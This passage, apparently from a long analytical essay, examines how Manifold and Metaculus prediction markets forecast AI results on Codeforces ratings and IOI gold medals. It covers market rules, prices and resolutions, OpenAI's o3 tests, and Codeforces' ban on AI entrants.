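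McAleese's rules required a lab to announce a Codeforces rating, and OpenAI did not convert its ICPC score into one. Bayesian's rules allowed more judgement about sources but also concerned a score on Codeforces. Skade could accept a substitute because he was grading his own forecast.

### Three related markets

The market *AI is #1 competitive coder in CodeForces by EOY2025?* attracted 47 traders, more than either of the two above. Accrue's *Mr Beastly*, a page on a site that tracks prediction markets, lists it as resolved and shows 4 per cent beside it. That figure is probably the last price, since the page also shows 1 per cent beside another resolved yes-or-no market. A last price of 4 per cent suggests that the market resolved "no". The page does not give the market's rules, so it is unclear whether a simulated rating could have counted or an AI had to top the actual leaderboard.

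In February 2025, traders gave a 95 per cent chance to *Will GPT-5 reach a 1000 rating on Codeforces?* The threshold was low, since o3's simulated rating was already far higher. GPT-5 later solved 11 of the 12 ICPC problems, so its ability is not in doubt. No record of the market's rules or outcome survives, but the remaining 5 per cent could have reflected the possibility that the rules required an official account or that OpenAI would never release a model called GPT-5.

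The December list that showed McAleese's market at 35 per cent also showed *AI model achieves superhuman ELO on Codeforces by June 1st 2027?* at 87 per cent. If both markets used the same standard, traders gave AI an 80 per cent chance of meeting it in the 17 months after the 2025 deadline if it had not already done so, since (87 − 35) / (100 − 35) = 0.8. The 2027 deadline has not yet passed, and no later price or early resolution has been found. The choice of standard matters considerably, because DeepSeek's 3471 of September 2026 is 514 points below the old threshold of 3985 but only 321 below the top human rating in May.

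### Too high on ratings, too low on most other things

These markets erred in the opposite direction from most AI forecasts. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, which fits Altman's hope of reaching number one by the end of 2025.

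Manifold traders were too optimistic about one benchmark in April and too cautious about another in July. On 12 July 2025, the page that showed McAleese's market at 25 per cent also showed a 55 per cent chance that an AI would exceed 85 per cent on FrontierMath before 2028. By Todd's account, models reached 94 per cent in September 2026, more than a year before that deadline. Todd had predicted 32 per cent for the end of 2026.

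The deadlines probably account for part of the difference. Over a single year, a forecast can fail because one release comes late or a lab chooses not to publish a number. Several confident predictions about 2025 failed. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false Aidan McLau's prediction, made with 60 per cent confidence, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. It rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human as mostly false.

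Another problem for the Codeforces markets was that a rating near 4000 requires a model to finish at or near the top repeatedly, not just beat most people, and a lab then has to publish the result as a rating. GrandCode's developers reported first places in three live rounds in March 2026, less than three months after the deadline, but the best published simulated rating was still more than 500 points below 3985.

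## Manifold markets on live Codeforces entry and on an olympiad gold medal

OpenAI's own tests of o3 settled one Manifold market but did not meet the conditions of another. The user patrik required an AI to compete on Codeforces itself, and in June 2025 he said that any period without such an AI would resolve to 0 per cent. Another user, jack, asked whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), and his market resolved "yes" after OpenAI published a test it had run on the previous year's olympiad problems.

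### A percentile that required an agent on the site

Manifold's *When will AIs be good at solving complex problems?* has a separate answer for each year. Each answer resolves to the percentage of Codeforces users rated below the best AI, so its price is an expected percentile, not a probability. If the best AI outranked 90 per cent of users, a "yes" share would pay Ṁ0.90 and a "no" share Ṁ0.10.

To qualify, an AI had to be a fully automated agent that read problems and submitted solutions through Codeforces' API, its interface for other programs. It could use at most $80 of computing per contest. patrik wanted to exclude systems like AlphaCode, whose mass sampling he compared to the work of a large team of humans. The rating could be the one on the site or the median from the last five contests. When a trader asked whether problems older than the AI's training data would count, patrik replied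 that ideally only live participation should count.

| Capture in 2025 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Traders | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 11 April | 82% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.3% | 11 | Ṁ4,514 |
| 12 July | not listed | 45% | 59% | 68% | 11 | Ṁ8,675 |

The April prices for 2025 onwards are close to OpenAI's claim for o3. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* puts o3's simulated rating at the 99.8th percentile and o1's at the 89th. Traders seem to have assumed that patrik would accept a simulated rating. His wording left some room for that, since a lab can also calculate a median over five past contests. The 82 per cent for 2024 may reflect doubt about whether o3, announced that December, came in time.

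Even on a lenient reading, o3 would have had trouble staying within the $80 cost limit. At OpenAI's 1,162 programs per problem, a round of six problems would need about 7,000 programs, leaving about one cent for each, which is very little for a reasoning model.

On 21 June, Manifold added a summary of a comment by patrik to the rules: if nobody could find a qualifying agent on Codeforces for a given period, that period would resolve to 0 per cent. The price then depended mostly on whether anyone would enter an agent. If q is the probability of a qualifying entry and such an agent would match o3's claimed percentile, then

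expected payout = q × 99.8% + (1 − q) × 0%

The July prices imply a q of about 45 per cent for 2025, 59 per cent for 2026 and 68 per cent for 2027. The April price for 2025 would have required a q of 98 per cent. The surviving comments don't show anyone doubting o3's ability more in July than in April, so the rule is the most likely cause of the fall. The number of traders stayed at 11 while the amount traded nearly doubled, so one or two people who had reread the rules could have caused the entire fall.

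A careful reader of the rules could have made a large profit, because in April a "no" share for 2025 cost about Ṁ0.018 and would pay Ṁ1 if the year resolved to 0 per cent. That resolution would give the April price a squared error of 0.96 and the July price an error of 0.20. If patrik had instead accepted o3's 99.8th percentile, the errors would be close to zero for April and 0.30 for July.

No record has been found of how the 2024 and 2025 answers resolved. The 2024 answer had disappeared from the list by 12 July, which suggests that patrik had resolved it. Under the position he took in June, both answers should have resolved to 0 per cent unless he knew of an agent that met his conditions.

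### Codeforces' ban on AI entrants

Codeforces has banned what patrik's market required. Codeforces' *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* (2024), dated 14 September, prohibits contestants in rated rounds from using AI to solve problems. It also covers people who take part out of competition, so an AI could not avoid the ban by entering unofficially. Comments on the market's page were already about a year old in April 2025, so the market predates the ban.

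A revised version, still on the site in April 2026, extends the ban to rounds announced as unrated. Contestants may use AI to translate a problem statement or complete minor syntax, but not to produce the algorithm or fix a rejected program. They may use it freely outside contests.

A lab could not easily get around this with an openly labelled account. In a post from around the end of 2023, MikeMirzayanov wrote that each account should ideally belong to one person. He tolerated accounts for a company's official use, but these do not take part in rated rounds. An AI could therefore have earned an official rating only with special permission or by breaking the rules.

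The API condition was also impossible to meet literally, because none of the methods Codeforces lists for its API submits a solution. They return information such as standings, ratings and past submissions. An agent would have had to use the website instead, which patrik would probably have accepted.

An AI agent could still enter secretly. When users asked how Codeforces would detect AI-written programs, MikeMirzayanov answered that the site could not strictly enforce every rule in online contests, just as it could not tell whether a contestant was secretly working with a large team. Traders therefore had some reason to give a qualifying agent a chance, but 45 per cent for 2025 looks high because patrik also had to be able to find the agent.

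GrandCode's live wins in March 2026 show how hard the conditions were to meet, even for a system that entered. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *GrandCode* that Codeforces removes accounts suspected of using AI and watches high-ranking ones more closely. They used a different account for each of the three rounds. Those results alone provide neither the five contests needed for a median nor an account with an established rating, so patrik could have ignored them and still followed his rules.

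### Gold on the 2024 olympiad problems

Each country can send up to four contestants to the IOI. On each of two days, they have five hours to solve three problems, and they can submit up to 50 programs per problem. They earn points for correctly solving parts of a problem, not for speed. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI before 2026?* required conditions substantially equivalent to those for humans: the same time limits and judging, no internet access and no prior access to the problems. The AI could use unlimited computing power. It had to be tested on the latest olympiad but did not have to take part in the event. jack tied the outcome to a Metaculus question, so the Manifold market would resolve "yes" if the Metaculus question did so before the deadline.

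OpenAI had already entered a model in the 2024 olympiad. The version of o1 tuned for the event generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, and a selection procedure chose which ones to submit, within the limit of 50 per problem. It scored 213 points out of 600, at the 49th percentile. Random selection would have averaged 156 points. If it had been allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the model would have scored 362.14, just above the gold threshold of about 360.

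OpenAI later tested o3 on the same six problems. This time OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem from the full statement and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. o3 scored 395.64, about 36 points above the threshold. It had learned in training to check its own work, for instance by writing a slow but simple program and comparing its output with that of a faster one.

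The test fits most of jack's rules, though much of the evidence comes from OpenAI alone:

| Condition | Evidence for o3 |
|---|---|
| Latest olympiad | Met: the 2025 olympiad had not yet taken place |
| At most 50 submissions per problem | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Problems unseen | OpenAI says its training data ended before the olympiad, and that a search found none of the problems in it |
| Same time limit | OpenAI says it followed the official rules, but its account of the o3 test gives no running time |

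The evidence is weakest on the time limit, because OpenAI states that the o1 system had ten hours for the six problems but gives no figure for o3. Since jack allowed unlimited hardware, OpenAI could have generated all the programs in parallel, so the limit was probably not a serious obstacle. The condition on unseen problems matters more, because nobody outside the company could inspect the training data.

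The Metaculus question *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (2022) resolved to 3 February 2025. The archived page does not give the reasons, but OpenAI's report appeared that month, and a Manifold trader cited the report and the Metaculus resolution together. Metaculus therefore appears to have accepted a lab's test of its own model, run after the olympiad.

### Forecasts before and after the result

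The olympiad result came earlier than most Metaculus forecasters expected. The last community prediction, from 42 forecasters, had a median of 28 November 2025 and a lower quartile of 1 March 2025, so it gave less than a 25 per cent chance of success by 3 February. It also implied just over a 50 per cent chance that an AI would succeed before 2026, while Manifold traders put the same event at 84 per cent on 31 January. The Manifold price was much closer to the outcome, but it came from only ten people.

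Metaculus gave its community a baseline score of 4.2, which is low mostly because the question was planned to close in 2079. The question was open for 874 of a planned 20,928 days, about 4.2 per cent, and the remaining days counted as zero. The average score while it was open must therefore have been about 100. On a date question, a forecast that spreads the probability evenly over the permitted range scores zero, and that is easy to beat when the range extends to 2079.

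Manifold traders were slow to notice that the event had happened. The price on 23 February was 87 per cent, with 17 traders. Metaculus had resolved its question by 9 March, but Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI before 2027?* was still at 86 per cent on 12 April, although jack's rules linked it to the same question. This market had 87 traders, so a small number of traders does not fully explain the delay. Anyone who checked Metaculus could have bought "yes" shares at Ṁ0.86 and collected Ṁ1.

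The market for 2026, which had 27 traders, resolved on 18 April. The trader who had used the market's page to point out OpenAI's report complained that "apparently nobody on manifold noticed until now".

### The earlier deadline and a changed rule

Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI before 2025?* resolved "no" on 1 January 2025, with 245 traders and a volume of Ṁ250,000. Its price had once been about 40 per cent, according to a comment generated by GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, but was far lower near the end. One trader argued for "no" because GPT-4 had not improved on GPT-3.5 at Codeforces problems, and because AI had become superhuman only in closed games where it could generate unlimited training data through self-play. Another replied that language models can improve at a particular task very suddenly.

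By November 2024 the price was below 10 per cent. One trader bought "yes" shares that month and in early December. After OpenAI announced o3, the trader hoped that someone would get access to the model in time to test it. Nobody outside the company did, and the trader sold before the deadline.

The date of the test determined whether it counted, so a December test on the 2024 problems would have qualified. OpenAI's account gives no date for its o3 test. If the company ran it privately in the last days of December, "yes" was arguably the right answer for 2024, and nobody on Manifold could have known. A January test is at least as plausible, because OpenAI used a later version of o3 than the one it had rated on Codeforces. Metaculus' date of 3 February probably reflects publication.

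jack had also changed a rule that turned out to be decisive. At first, the AI had to be public before the olympiad took place. In about 2023 he dropped this requirement, asked instead that the AI use no training data from the olympiad, and offered to compensate anyone who wanted to reverse an earlier trade. The 2024 olympiad was in September and OpenAI announced o3 in December, so under the original rule o3's score on the 2024 problems could not have counted.

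### What strict and loose rules cost

patrik's rules protected his market from a lab's choices about which past rounds to use and how to simulate them. But his market dealt in percentiles, where those choices matter little near the top. By OpenAI's conversion, a rating of 2092 is already at the 96th percentile, so even replacing OpenAI's figure for o4-mini with the 2116 from Zheng and colleagues would have lowered the payout by only about four percentage points. Requiring a live agent could lower it by nearly a hundred.

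A result of 0 per cent would also mislead anyone who read it as a measure of ability, because it would rank the best AI below every human on the site. patrik could have cancelled the trades for any year in which no AI entered, or accepted outside tests on newly published problems. Either rule would have excluded self-reported ratings without counting the lack of an entrant as poor performance.

jack's looser rules had a different weakness. A medal has a sharp threshold, and o3 passed it by 36 points, less than the 57 that OpenAI's selection procedure had added to the earlier model's score. A lab that tried several versions of a model or several ways of choosing submissions, and published only the best, could turn a near miss into gold. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3, but jack's rules did not require it to disclose how many attempts it had made. Bayesian's clause about reliable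 sources left the same opening.

Later results supported the early "yes" in this case. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that OpenAI entered the online track of the 2025 olympiad, with the same five-hour limit and 50 submissions as the contestants. The company said its system placed behind only five of the 330 humans. OpenAI used a group of general models, none of them trained specially for the olympiad. A market that required participation in the event would therefore also have resolved "yes" before 2026, but some months later.

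Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer another way to check such claims. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) noted that companies often claimed gold without disclosing their methods. They reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b by generating many programs, grouping those that behaved alike and ranking the groups. Other researchers can repeat that test, including the choice of submissions, instead of relying on a lab's account.
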